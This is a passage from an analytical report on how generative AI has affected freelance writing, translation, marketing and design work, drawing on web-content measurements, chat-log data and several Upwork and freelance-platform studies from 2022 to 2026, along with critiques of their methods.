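More recent measurements cover the web as a whole instead of press releases. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of the two detectors they used. By August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

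The plateau could still be real, because old pages stay online and the share of AI text on the web can keep rising even if its share of *new* pages is constant. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the company Graphite that found a stable AI share of new English-language articles from early 2025 to early 2026. But a constant share of new pages would normally give steady growth, and the pace here nearly doubled. Either AI's share of new text went up in some parts of the web or AI helped sites publish more pages, and both would matter to people who write for a living.

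Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a much lower total, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged and did not correct for those it missed, though it is hard to say whether this explains the whole gap. Pew found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams found far more AI text on .com sites than on .gov or .edu sites, so AI use is more common in commercial writing than in official or academic writing.

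AI-generated text is particularly common on LinkedIn, where companies and consultants promote themselves. Between April and June 2026, the detection company Pangram classified 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, compared with 10% on the newsletter platform Substack, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reports that Pangram collected the posts from users of its browser extension who agreed to share what they saw. People who install an AI detector may have unusual feeds, and Pangram profits from concern about AI text, so the ranking of platforms is probably more reliable than the percentages.

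### What chat records can and can't add

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people type, so their records don't depend on users remembering their use accurately or being willing to admit it. Both companies have published breakdowns of use by task, and writing makes up a large share of OpenAI's. Bick and colleagues compared these records with their own survey and found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists for the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

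The mismatch comes largely from how the companies sort chats. Suppose a press officer pastes in a draft and asks for a version half as long. O*NET would treat this as part of writing a press release, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it may label the request as editing. A lawyer's request to shorten a brief would get the same label. Because "editing" mixes marketing and public relations work with work from other occupations, the 15% can't be used to estimate how much marketing and public relations work goes through ChatGPT. In Anthropic's data, the largest category was designing computer systems, at 16.7%. Task shares in the two companies' records correlate at only 0.38, partly because their users differ. Exposure indices that draw on chat records, such as Anthropic's observed exposure, have the same classification problem.

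Chat shares wouldn't measure adoption rates even if every chat were sorted correctly. A task's share of chats depends on how many people do the task, what fraction of them use AI for it, and how many messages they need. If a marketer sends thirty messages to settle on a slogan and one to get a product description, the slogan will count thirty times as much in the message total, even though the product description is more likely to have replaced paid work. The data sets that Bick and colleagues compared also left out employer accounts, which an agency would probably use for client work.

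### Reported use by task

The table below lists the most relevant task rates. The figures from Bick and colleagues cover everyone who does the task, whatever their occupation, so "research reports" includes reports by scientists as well as market researchers.

| Task | Reported AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents for technical information | 61.3% | Bick and colleagues |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% | Bick and colleagues |
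| Analysing data for trends | 57.5% | Bick and colleagues |
| Drafting parts of press releases | 57% | PR Newswire |
| Developing marketing plans or strategies | 55.0% | Bick and colleagues |
| Designing websites | 54.6% | Bick and colleagues |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | Bick and colleagues |

The rate for strategy is almost as high as the rate for drafting. This doesn't show that AI threatens senior staff as much as junior ones, because the question was only whether AI helps with a task. A director who asks for ten possible audiences and rejects nine would answer yes, and so would a junior writer who pastes in a finished press release. The low rate for checking fits the earlier expectation that companies would be slow to hand approval over to AI, although that row includes many jobs outside communications, some with strict rules on confidential data.

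AI text can also appear where no paid work existed before. Visokay and colleagues found the highest share, 27.5%, among the websites that other sites link to least, including those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a roofing contractor in France. Some such businesses would once have paid a local copywriter. Others would have written the text themselves or left the page blank, so AI displaced no paid work there.

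Surveys of workers have the opposite limitation. Bick and colleagues asked only people with jobs about AI at work. In the earlier hotel example, the marketing manager would raise the adoption rate, but the freelancer would not be asked if the hotel chain had been their last remaining client.

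## Freelance platforms in the first year after ChatGPT

On freelance platforms such as Upwork, clients advertise short jobs and freelancers bid for them. Several research teams collected platform records from before and after ChatGPT's release. They all found that writing or translation declined relative to other freelance work, but their estimates of the decline range from 2% to 59%. Much of this range arises because the teams measured different things.

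### Why platforms show change early

A client can stop buying freelance writing without dismissing anyone. Employees are harder to replace because their jobs also include emails, meetings and dealing with clients, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, in which the researchers who ran the main Upwork study explain it.

Freelance jobs are also short. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied a large platform that asked to stay anonymous. Clients there expected about half of their writing and translation jobs to last three weeks or less, so many had to decide within weeks of ChatGPT's release whether to pay a person again.

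Each job also leaves a dated record. A freelancer's Upwork profile lists past jobs and what they paid, and job posts are tagged with the required skills and often give an expected length and budget. So researchers can count jobs week by week for something as narrow as blog writing, which they can't do with official statistics.

Freelancers on these platforms are not typical of communications and marketing workers. Only about 16% of those in the main Upwork study lived in the United States, and the average freelancer started a job roughly every three months. On the platform studied in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 92% of freelancers came from developing economies. Their losses would not appear in US employment figures, even where the clients were American.

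### The jobs freelancers won

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), the main Upwork study, followed about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected fields, such as data entry and administrative support. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. The gap was still growing when the data ended.

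The fall in earnings is less certain than the fall in jobs. Without the study's control variables, the fall in earnings shrinks to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant, while the fall in jobs shrinks to 1.5% and stays significant. The controls include each person's past income and number of past jobs, and AI could have changed both after November 2022.

*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators on another large platform with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could barely affect, between May 2022 and October 2023. It matched translators with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs, which left 2,276 people. Relative to the designers, the translators' number of jobs fell by 9.0% and their earnings by 29.7%. By the same method, web developers' number of jobs rose by 6.4% and their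 earnings by 66.5%.

Construction is an awkward baseline for 2023 because high interest rates discourage building. A slump in building work would make both translators and web developers appear to have done better than they did, so it can't explain the translators' losses, though it could explain some of the developers' gains.

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which AI reduces both the time a freelancer needs for each job and the number of clients who need a freelancer. While AI is weak, the time saved matters more, so freelancers gain from each improvement. Past an "inflection point", each improvement hurts them because the lost clients matter more. They then looked at eleven more markets and treated the release of GPT-4 as a further improvement. Freelancers in markets that depended heavily on producing text, including writing, lost from the start. In some other markets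 they went from gaining to losing, and in none did they go from losing to gaining. This agrees with the model, but two releases within four months are a limited test of a theory about how AI affects work over its whole development.

### The jobs clients advertised

Job posts show what work clients wanted to buy, regardless of who did it. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients tended to request together, then compared groups that AI could easily automate with manual-intensive ones. According to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), posts for automation-prone writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work. Posts for writing alone fell by about 30%.

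Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 clusters of similar skills. They used GPT-4o to help label each cluster according to what the original ChatGPT could do. They called a cluster "substitutable" if a non-expert with ChatGPT could do the job about as well as a freelancer. Twelve clusters met that test, nearly all of them in writing and translation. In 59 "complementary" clusters, the client still needed an expert, but ChatGPT could at least halve the expert's time. The other 45 were "unaffected" and served as the comparison group. Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. The complementary clusters showed no clear change overall.

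Liu and colleagues found a similar figure using 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023. They divided the platform into 1,082 small markets and used a published exposure index to identify those with work close to ChatGPT's abilities. In these exposed markets, job posts fell by 22.1% and freelancers' bids by 16.8%, relative to the other markets. The exposed group covers much more than writing and includes most programming, but posts fell by a similar 23.5% in exposed markets other than programming.

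### Which writing jobs disappeared, and which jobs grew

Job posts fell more for some kinds of writing than for others. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that, compared with the expected trend, posts dropped by 59% for "About Us" pages, 52% for writing about real estate, and 20% for blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters. Posts for fiction, editing and explainer video scripts showed no significant fall.

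An "About Us" page is an easy job to hand to ChatGPT, because the client already knows the facts and can quickly judge whether the text is good enough. The real estate figure may also reflect the US housing market, which slowed sharply when mortgage rates rose in 2022, leaving agents with fewer homes to describe. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution in interpreting individual clusters, some of which may already have been following a different trend before ChatGPT.

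Clients cut back mostly on short jobs. In the substitutable clusters, posts for jobs of up to three weeks fell by about a quarter, while the declines for longer jobs were smaller and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also split the exposed markets by average budget and found that posts fell by about 26% in the low-budget markets and about 17% in the high-budget ones.

Clients who kept posting jobs don't seem to have offered less money. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the average budget for substitutable work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier study of Google Translate, in which translators' earnings fell although prices changed little. At least at first, freelancers on these platforms lost money because they had fewer jobs, so a study of hourly rates would have missed most of the lost income.

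Demand for some kinds of work grew. Job posts for building AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled, and machine-learning posts rose by 24% according to the paper's abstract, or 29% according to its detailed results. Most of this work is programming, though companies may well use the chatbots to answer customers. Demand also increased for lead generation, the marketing work of finding potential customers and their contact details. The reason is unclear, but AI may have made it cheaper to write to thousands of strangers, so that companies needed more names.

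### Conflicting results for designers

The evidence on image work is less consistent. Hui and colleagues repeated their analysis for freelancers who offered design, art and image editing, using DALL-E 2's release in April 2022 as the dividing date. They found that jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%, almost identical to the falls for writers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for image work fell by 17%.

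Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image work, whether they dated the change from July 2022 or from ChatGPT's release. The second estimate is precise enough that a 17% drop on their platform looks unlikely, since its margin of error extends only to a fall of about 11%. Teutloff and colleagues included graphic design in their comparison group of unaffected work because the first ChatGPT couldn't make pictures. Their results for writing hardly changed when they removed it.

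The platforms may have had different kinds of design clients, and "image work" covers both quick illustrations and brand identities. Writing work fell in every study that measured it, so the evidence of early displacement is stronger for copywriters than for designers.

### Why the estimates run from 2% to 59%

The table gives each study's result for the writing or translation work closest to communications and marketing. If a study has no separate figure for that work, the table gives its result for exposed work as a whole.

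| Study | What it counted | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per writer per month | Freelancers in less affected fields | −2% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs per translator per month | Similar construction designers | −9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts in exposed markets | Less exposed markets | −22% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts in 12 substitutable clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | −24% |
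| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Posts for writing | Manual-intensive work | about −30% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for "About Us" pages | 45 unaffected clusters | −59% |

The 2% figure in the table is misleading because it isn't a true percentage fall in jobs. In an average month, only 18% of the freelancers in the Upwork sample started any job, so most monthly counts were zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but equals 0 for no jobs and 0.88 for one job.

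Suppose that 18 out of 100 writers have one job each and two of them lose it. The number of jobs falls by 11%, but the average of the transformed values across all 100 writers falls only from 0.159 to 0.141. Reading that drop of 0.018 as a percentage gives "2%".

Other results in the same paper suggest that something like this happened. A writer's chance of starting at least one job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about a tenth of the usual rate. Writers who did get work had 4.7% fewer jobs. A rough calculation combining the two effects puts the fall in writers' jobs at 11% to 14%. The 5.2% figure for earnings has a similar problem, and counting the money in cents instead of dollars would roughly double it. The percentages from Qiao and colleagues should be read with the same caution, because their sample also includes many months without work.

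Another reason the Upwork figure is low is that Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023 and could see only people who still had one. If a copywriter gave up in February and closed their account, the data doesn't include their lost income.

Posts also fall further than hires, because some posts never lead to a contract. On the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, matches between a client and a freelancer fell by about 10%, roughly half as much as posts. Part of this difference arises because their method of handling small counts shrinks the percentage for matches. Hui and colleagues described their results as largely consistent with Liu's, but they were citing an early version of that paper, which reported a fall of 3.87%. The figures in the revised version are several times as large.

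The comparison group matters just as much. More than half of the 24% gap that Teutloff and colleagues found comes from growth in the unaffected clusters, where posts rose by 17% after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the substitutable clusters fell. The paper subtracts 17% from 24% to get an outright fall of 7%, but the two effects should be multiplied, and 1.17 × 0.76 gives a fall of about 11%. The 24% is the better measure of AI's effect only if substitutable work such as writing would otherwise have grown as fast as everything else.

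The largest declines are in narrow categories. An average over all writing shows a smaller decline because it includes editing and fiction, which held up, along with "About Us" pages, which didn't. The worst of a dozen clusters also tends to be one where chance exaggerated the decline.

The studies suggest that clients' job posts for writing fell by a fifth to a third relative to other freelance work within about nine months. The number of jobs per writer probably fell by somewhat more than a tenth. That is much more than 2%, but far less than the collapse suggested by the figure for "About Us" pages.

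### Could something else explain the fall?

Demand for online services weakened after its pandemic boom, and companies cut their marketing budgets in 2022 as interest rates rose. The platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied had no general slump, since posts in the unaffected clusters grew, but a slump confined to writing is harder to rule out.

The researchers checked whether earlier trends or seasonal changes could explain the losses. The affected and comparison groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues reran their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, in November 2021, and found no effect, which suggests that writing work doesn't normally drop at the end of the year. Teutloff and colleagues did the same with a false date in May 2022. Hui and colleagues compared the affected freelancers with their own results in the same months of the previous year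 and still found losses.

None of these checks would detect a coincidental shock to writing budgets in the winter of 2022. The pattern of the losses is better evidence against that explanation. Translation into Western European languages fell by 23%, while translation into less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well at the time, fell less. A marketing director cutting costs would have no reason to spare the Arabic version of a brochure. The fall in translation jobs also got steeper after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

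Spillovers into the comparison group, the weakness of the method described earlier, are a more difficult problem. Hui and colleagues argue that ChatGPT probably hurt their comparison occupations a little too, so the true loss is larger than their estimate. Displaced writers may also have started bidding for data entry jobs, which would have taken work from the people there and made the writers' losses look smaller. Even if AI caused all of the 17% growth in Teutloff's unaffected clusters, which seems unlikely, its effect on writing would still be the outright fall of about 11%.

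Clients could also have taken their writing jobs elsewhere. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research in which few freelancers worked on several platforms at once and employers rarely swapped online hiring for ordinary hiring. Teutloff and colleagues report that traffic to their platform's website stayed about the same. Neither check is strong, because the research on hiring predates ChatGPT and overall traffic can hold steady while writing clients leave.

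Teutloff and colleagues found that applications per post rose by about 22% in the substitutable clusters, almost entirely because there were fewer posts. The total number of applications didn't go up, so a flood of new applicants is unlikely. But if ChatGPT made polished applications easy to produce, the same number of applications could still have become less informative, and clients may have given up because they could no longer tell good writers from bad ones.

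None of these studies observed what clients did instead of hiring a freelancer. A marketing assistant may have written a page with ChatGPT, the client may have written it alone, or no one may have written it. Job posts look the same in all three cases. For the freelancer, the first two are task displacement, while the third would be an ordinary loss of business.

### Experienced freelancers were not spared

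In the experiments described earlier, ChatGPT helped weak writers more than strong ones. On Upwork, Hui and colleagues found that stronger records did not reduce writers' losses, although a good reputation usually protects people in a downturn. They judged quality by past jobs, past income, the skill level earlier clients had asked for, hourly rate, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. By their estimate, jobs fell by about 1.7% for writers without the badge and 4.1% for those with it.

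Brookings states that high-skill freelancers were hit disproportionately, while the paper calls the evidence "suggestive". The paper's wording is safer. Because the data include so many months without work, the study's measure reflects the number of jobs lost more than the proportion. Busy freelancers, who had more jobs to lose, could therefore appear to be hit harder even if everyone lost the same share. The researchers also recorded the badges, rates and success scores in April 2023, after the decline in work had begun.

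Other studies support the weaker claim that experience gave no protection. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts for substitutable work fell by about 17% when aimed at novices and about 26% when aimed at veterans, though the difference could be due to chance. Qiao and colleagues were surprised to find that experienced translators were more likely to leave the market than newer ones.

Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have been quicker to use AI themselves. They also point out that top freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices much. If a client can get an acceptable text for almost nothing, it is harder to justify hiring a writer at $80 an hour than one at $15.

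In work that AI complements, posts seeking inexperienced freelancers fell by about 15%, with no significant change in posts for intermediate or veteran ones. This seems at odds with experiments in which AI helped beginners most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped clients' own junior staff do jobs that clients used to send to cheap freelancers. The experiments couldn't have detected this, because the researchers gave the tools to workers and there were no clients who could use them instead.

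### How freelancers responded

Clients reacted faster than freelancers. In the exposed markets that Liu and colleagues studied, job posts fell by about a tenth immediately and kept falling, while bids hardly changed at first and then declined more slowly. Competition for each job soon increased, with the average number of bids per post rising by about 14%. AI may have encouraged freelancers to stay, since it cut the time they needed for any job they won.

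Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers bid for fewer jobs, moved towards other fields and sought higher-value contracts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* notes that some withdrew from the platform as demand fell. These are sensible responses to the loss of short, cheap jobs, though freelancers who bid for higher-value contracts may not win them.

Liu and colleagues tracked one such move, the shift into programming. Programming jobs on their platform paid about 44% more than others, and ChatGPT could turn a plain request into working code. They followed 132,260 freelancers who had placed bids both before and after the release. Those with top ratings increased the programming share of their bids by about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for everyone else. So although a strong reputation didn't save freelancers' old work, those who had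 one were more likely to find new work.

Many of the freelancers who shifted towards programming already did some of it. The study measures how far they shifted, not how many started from nothing, so it does not show that thousands of copywriters became software developers. Clients' demand for programming had also fallen, by about as much as for other work exposed to generative AI, and bids per job rose faster in programming than elsewhere.

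Moving to programming still seems to have helped the freelancers who did it. Freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and stayed in exposed work without shifting to programming saw their monthly income fall by 20.8% relative to people who worked only in less exposed fields. Those who shifted had no significant loss. Some of this difference must reflect who moved, since those freelancers tended to have better ratings and higher earnings to begin with. A struggling writer might not have done as well by switching. For those who stayed, Liu and colleagues put the loss at about $1,230 a year, equal to about 18% of average income per person in the developing economies where most of these freelancers lived.

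## Freelance platforms by 2026: what clients stopped buying and what they buy now

The studies of ChatGPT's first year end in 2023, when many clients were still trying out the tools. Records from Upwork run to the first half of 2026, by which time clients had had three years to decide which jobs they still wanted to pay a freelancer to do.

The most detailed account comes from Chin and colleagues, who compared Upwork job posts with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Their main theme, that AI goes together with larger and more varied projects, suits the commercial interests of their employers, OpenAI and Upwork. But Upwork has no reason to exaggerate the fall in writing work, so that finding is easier to trust.

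### Writing shrank while video grew

Content writing, which covers blog posts, articles and scripts, made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. For professional and business writing, which includes proposals and résumés, the shares were 10.2% and 0.4%. Video and animation made up about 1% of conversations but 10% of posts.

These gaps don't show that people used ChatGPT instead of hiring someone, because the sample of about 37,000 conversations came from consumer accounts and included personal use. A bedtime story, for example, would count as content writing, though hardly anyone paid freelancers for those. Changes in job posts over time are better evidence. From early 2023 to early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall, while video and animation posts grew by about a third relative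 to the marketplace.

In early 2025, content writing's share of ChatGPT use was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If the ChatGPT share was already near 14.5%, content writing made up nearly 5% of Upwork posts in early 2023. By this rough estimate, it has since lost about three-quarters of that share.

The table shows the most recent year of changes in the categories closest to communications and marketing.

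| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Market research and product reviews | 0.89% | 0.80% | −0.09 | −10% |
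| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Digital marketing | 8.32% | 8.51% | +0.19 | +2% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 1.11% | 1.31% | +0.20 | +18% |

Lead generation and telemarketing also gained, by 0.38 points.

Content writing lost nearly a third of its remaining share in a single year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) had called this kind of substitution "limited and transitional". It may be limited, since writing was never a large part of Upwork's business, but so far it doesn't look transitional. The report also listed sales and marketing copywriting as affected. That category isn't among the fifteen largest gains or losses of the following year, so its share moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point,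 though for a small category that could still be a large relative drop.

Graphic design's small loss of share probably means nothing. The shares must add up to 100%, and mobile app development alone gained 2.27 points. If the other categories had lost those points in proportion to their size, graphic design would have lost about 0.25 points, more than it did. Illustration's share fell much further, so "design" is too broad a category for judging who is losing work to image generators.

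Strategy work gained share even though people in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported using AI for marketing strategy about as often as for most other tasks. Clients evidently use AI to think about strategy and still pay people for strategy work.

### A rising share of a smaller market

Chin and colleagues published each category's share of posts but not the number of posts, and a share can rise while the number falls. That could easily happen on Upwork, where total posts fell between early 2023 and early 2025. Upwork (2026) also reported 763,000 active clients at the end of June 2026, 4% fewer than a year earlier.

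Suppose that posts also fell by 4% over that year, from 100,000 to 96,000. Digital marketing's share rose from 8.32% to 8.51%, but its posts would have fallen from 8,320 to about 8,170, leaving freelancers with about 150 fewer jobs to bid for. Video and animation would still have grown, from 8,600 posts to about 9,580, and content writing would have fallen by a third, from 1,840 to about 1,220.

The number of clients is only a rough guide to the number of posts, since each client may post more or fewer jobs than before. If total posts fell by more than 14%, even the number of video posts fell.

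### Bigger projects at almost the same hourly rate

Chin and colleagues also compared AI-related job posts with other posts. They call a post AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants a freelancer to improve AI output. A request to build a chatbot for a bank would qualify, as would a request to clean up ten AI-written articles.

AI-related projects are larger than others, but they pay about the same per hour. Fixed-price budgets were about 70% higher in AI-related posts. Some of that difference comes from the kind of work, and comparing posts in the same field and month reduces it to 52%. The same comparison reduces the gap in hourly rates from 9% to 1.5%. But freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. A client who pays 1.5% more per hour for 41% more hours spends about 43% more, which is not far from the 52%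 gap in fixed budgets.

This makes one of Upwork's headline figures look much less impressive. The *Future Workforce Index* (Upwork, 2026) reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. That figure measures earnings, whereas Chin and colleagues used the rates that clients posted, so the two needn't match. Still, most of the 34% difference probably reflects who does AI work. People who build AI systems earned more than people who do data entry long before ChatGPT, so a copywriter shouldn't expect to earn 34% more by adding "AI" to a profile.

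The same release shows AI work splitting into better-paid and worse-paid kinds. New contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings in that category rose by about 65%. In professional services where an expert uses AI within an established field, volume grew by 72% and earnings rose by 22%. Upwork concludes that judgment is gaining value and plain execution is losing it. That may be true, but a category that nearly doubles in a year also attracts many small trial jobs, which would lower the average even if no client paid less for the same work.

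### How AI can split a job or regroup its tasks

In the economic theory behind these findings, specialists are better at each task, but the client must brief every one of them and fit their work together. The size of a job depends on whether a generalist's slower work costs the client less than this extra coordination.

A hypothetical client needs text, images and a layout for a campaign page. Three specialists charge $100 each, and each of the two handovers between them takes $30 worth of the client's time, so the total is $360. A generalist who is slower at all three tasks charges $130 per task, or $390 in total, so the client hires the specialists.

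AI can change this result in either direction. If it helps the generalist work faster and charge $110 per task, the generalist costs $330 and the client posts one larger job instead of three small ones. If AI also makes briefing easier and cuts the cost of each handover to $5, the specialists cost $310 and the work stays divided among them. AI takes over a whole task only in a third case, where the client writes the text with ChatGPT and posts a smaller job for the images and layout.

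Chin and colleagues cite recent models of each process. Gans studies how AI changes the effort it takes to pass context from one task to another. Garicano, Li and Wu distinguish weak bundles, whose tasks are easy to separate, from strong bundles, whose tasks depend on each other. AI can take over a task in a weak bundle and leave the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the person keeps all the tasks and does some of them with AI.

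A blog post is easy to separate from the rest of a campaign, while a video's script, footage and editing depend on one another. The theory would therefore predict roughly what happened on Upwork, where content writing fell and video grew. A much simpler explanation, that the early tools were better at writing than at making videos, would predict the same pattern, so Upwork's figures don't show which explanation is right.

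*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models another way to divide a job, into doing the work and judging it. In the model, a 10% fall in the human labour needed for execution cuts total labour per unit of output by 7.5% in an occupation where people mostly execute and by 5.7% in one where they do more judging. The percentages are illustrative, but the larger fall in execution-heavy work is directly relevant to freelancers, because many of them sell execution while their clients do the judging for free.

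### Unusual combinations of tasks

To see whether AI had regrouped tasks, Chin and colleagues sorted the work in Upwork posts into more than 400 standard tasks. AI-related posts contained only slightly more tasks than others, averaging 3.35 compared with 3.19, but the combinations differed more. The researchers counted how often clients had requested each pair of tasks together before generative AI and called a pair uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts. On average, 8.4% of the pairs in an AI-related post were uncommon, compared with 2.4% in other posts.

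Part of this difference comes from the definition. A client who wants AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics is requesting a combination that could hardly have been common in 2021. According to a breakdown in the appendix, about 7 of every 100 task pairs in AI-related posts were uncommon, and only 2 of those 7 joined two traditional tasks. Among all traditional pairs in these posts, 3.4% were uncommon, not far above the 2.4% for posts without AI, although the two averages weight posts differently.

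Clients have mostly added AI tasks to familiar kinds of projects, and have recombined traditional tasks with each other much less. Chin and colleagues caution that their result does not prove that AI caused traditional tasks to recombine.

Between 2023 and 2025, video production, social media campaign management and marketing automation gained share within AI-related posts, while AI-generated written content lost share. So the writing jobs that disappeared have not simply come back as jobs writing with AI. The tasks in AI-related posts also became more varied. Chin and colleagues measured this with an "effective number" of tasks, which is 1 divided by the sum of the tasks' squared shares. Two equally common tasks give 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.2. The effective number rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025.

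### Why larger budgets don't show that AI created work

Clients who ask for AI work may be bigger companies with more money. Comparing job posts in the same field and month doesn't remove that difference, because a multinational and a corner shop can both post a job for a product video in March.

Small jobs may also have left the platform, which would raise the average budget even as freelancers lost work. Suppose ten clients have AI-related projects, five worth $100 and five worth $500, so the average is $300. If the five clients with $100 projects use ChatGPT instead, the average on the platform rises to $500, but freelancers lose half the jobs and total spending on them falls from $3,000 to $2,500.

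The ChatGPT and Upwork records aren't linked, so nobody can tell whether a client who stopped posting writing jobs started writing with ChatGPT. Categories that were common in ChatGPT did tend to lose share on Upwork. Of the 63 categories, 43 were either common in ChatGPT and lost share or less common and gained it. Chin and colleagues treat this pattern as descriptive, along with their figures on budgets and hours.

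### Whether price now counts for more than experience

If AI lets a beginner produce roughly what an expert does, clients might stop considering experience and hire the cheapest person. Economists call this commoditization. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for it among 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

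They divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-presentation, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. The first three stand for human capital, meaning education, experience and skill. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then built a statistical model for each quarter that predicted from the four parts how many contracts each freelancer would win. To measure how much each part raised or lowered the prediction, they calculated its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. For example, in a model with only reputation and credentials, if reputation adds three contracts to the prediction when it is added first but only one when it is added after credentials, its Shapley value is two.

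Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare fields with high and low exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release. Contracts fell by about 7% in the most exposed field relative to an unexposed one. More than half of the quarterly counts are zero, so the true percentage fall is probably larger, as in the main Upwork study of the first year. The combined contribution of the three human capital parts fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters the changes were larger, at −10.1% and +1.8%.

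The 7.8% measures how much the human capital parts of the profile now lower the predicted number of contracts for people in exposed fields. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* instead describes it as human capital becoming less important for predicting who gets hired. The four contributions have to add up to the prediction, so when demand for translators falls, some part of the profile must account for the fall. A translator's job title, work history and past contracts all identify them as a translator, and the hourly rate mostly doesn't. The human capital parts would therefore show a decline even if clients valued experience as much as ever.

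Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that lower demand automatically produces the total decline. They consider it informative that the decline was spread almost evenly across the three parts while price moved in the opposite direction. But one would also expect an even spread if all three parts reveal the freelancer's field.

A second test in the same paper is more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. That gap narrowed by an additional 6.2% in the most exposed field, and by 10.3% in the final year. The gap between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by 3.2%, which could be chance, and by 7.9% in the final year. The UCLA summary describes the 7.9% as cheaper workers winning more contracts, but the gap would also narrow if they lost work more slowly than expensive ones.

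The researchers also shuffled the exposure scores at random among the 102 fields 2,000 times. For the final year, about 17% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one for human capital and about 12% for price, but only 0.5% produced both. Neither result is strong alone, but the two together are hard to explain by chance. They also fit the earlier finding that a good record didn't protect writers on Upwork.

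### No separate results for writers or designers

Siddiq and Zhang assumed that the effect grows in proportion to a published exposure score, so their result for each field depends on that field's score and isn't a separate estimate.

| Upwork field | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 |
| Social media and PR services | 0.64 |
| Content writing and copywriting | 0.62 |
| Editing and proofreading | 0.53 |
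| Market research | 0.23 |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 0.22 |
| Social media marketing | 0.02 |
| Graphic design | 0.00 |

On this assumption, the 7% fall for translators would correspond to a little over 5% for writers. Some of the scores are hard to believe, though. "Social media and PR services" and "social media marketing" are nearly the same work, but their scores are at opposite ends of the scale because a language model matched one to public relations specialists and the other to search marketing strategists.

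Graphic design has a score of zero because the scores describe what a text model can do. The UCLA summary bases its claim that visual fields seem safe for now on that score, not on what happened to designers. If image generators have taken work from designers, the comparison group was also affected, and the study's estimates for writers are too small. The study also leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026 and applies the hourly rates posted that month to all five years.

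### Lower offers and repair work

Posted budgets show what a client was initially prepared to pay, not what the freelancer accepted. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, including 11 in design and media and 9 in marketing and writing. Twenty-one used AI in their work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work; thirteen were in both groups.

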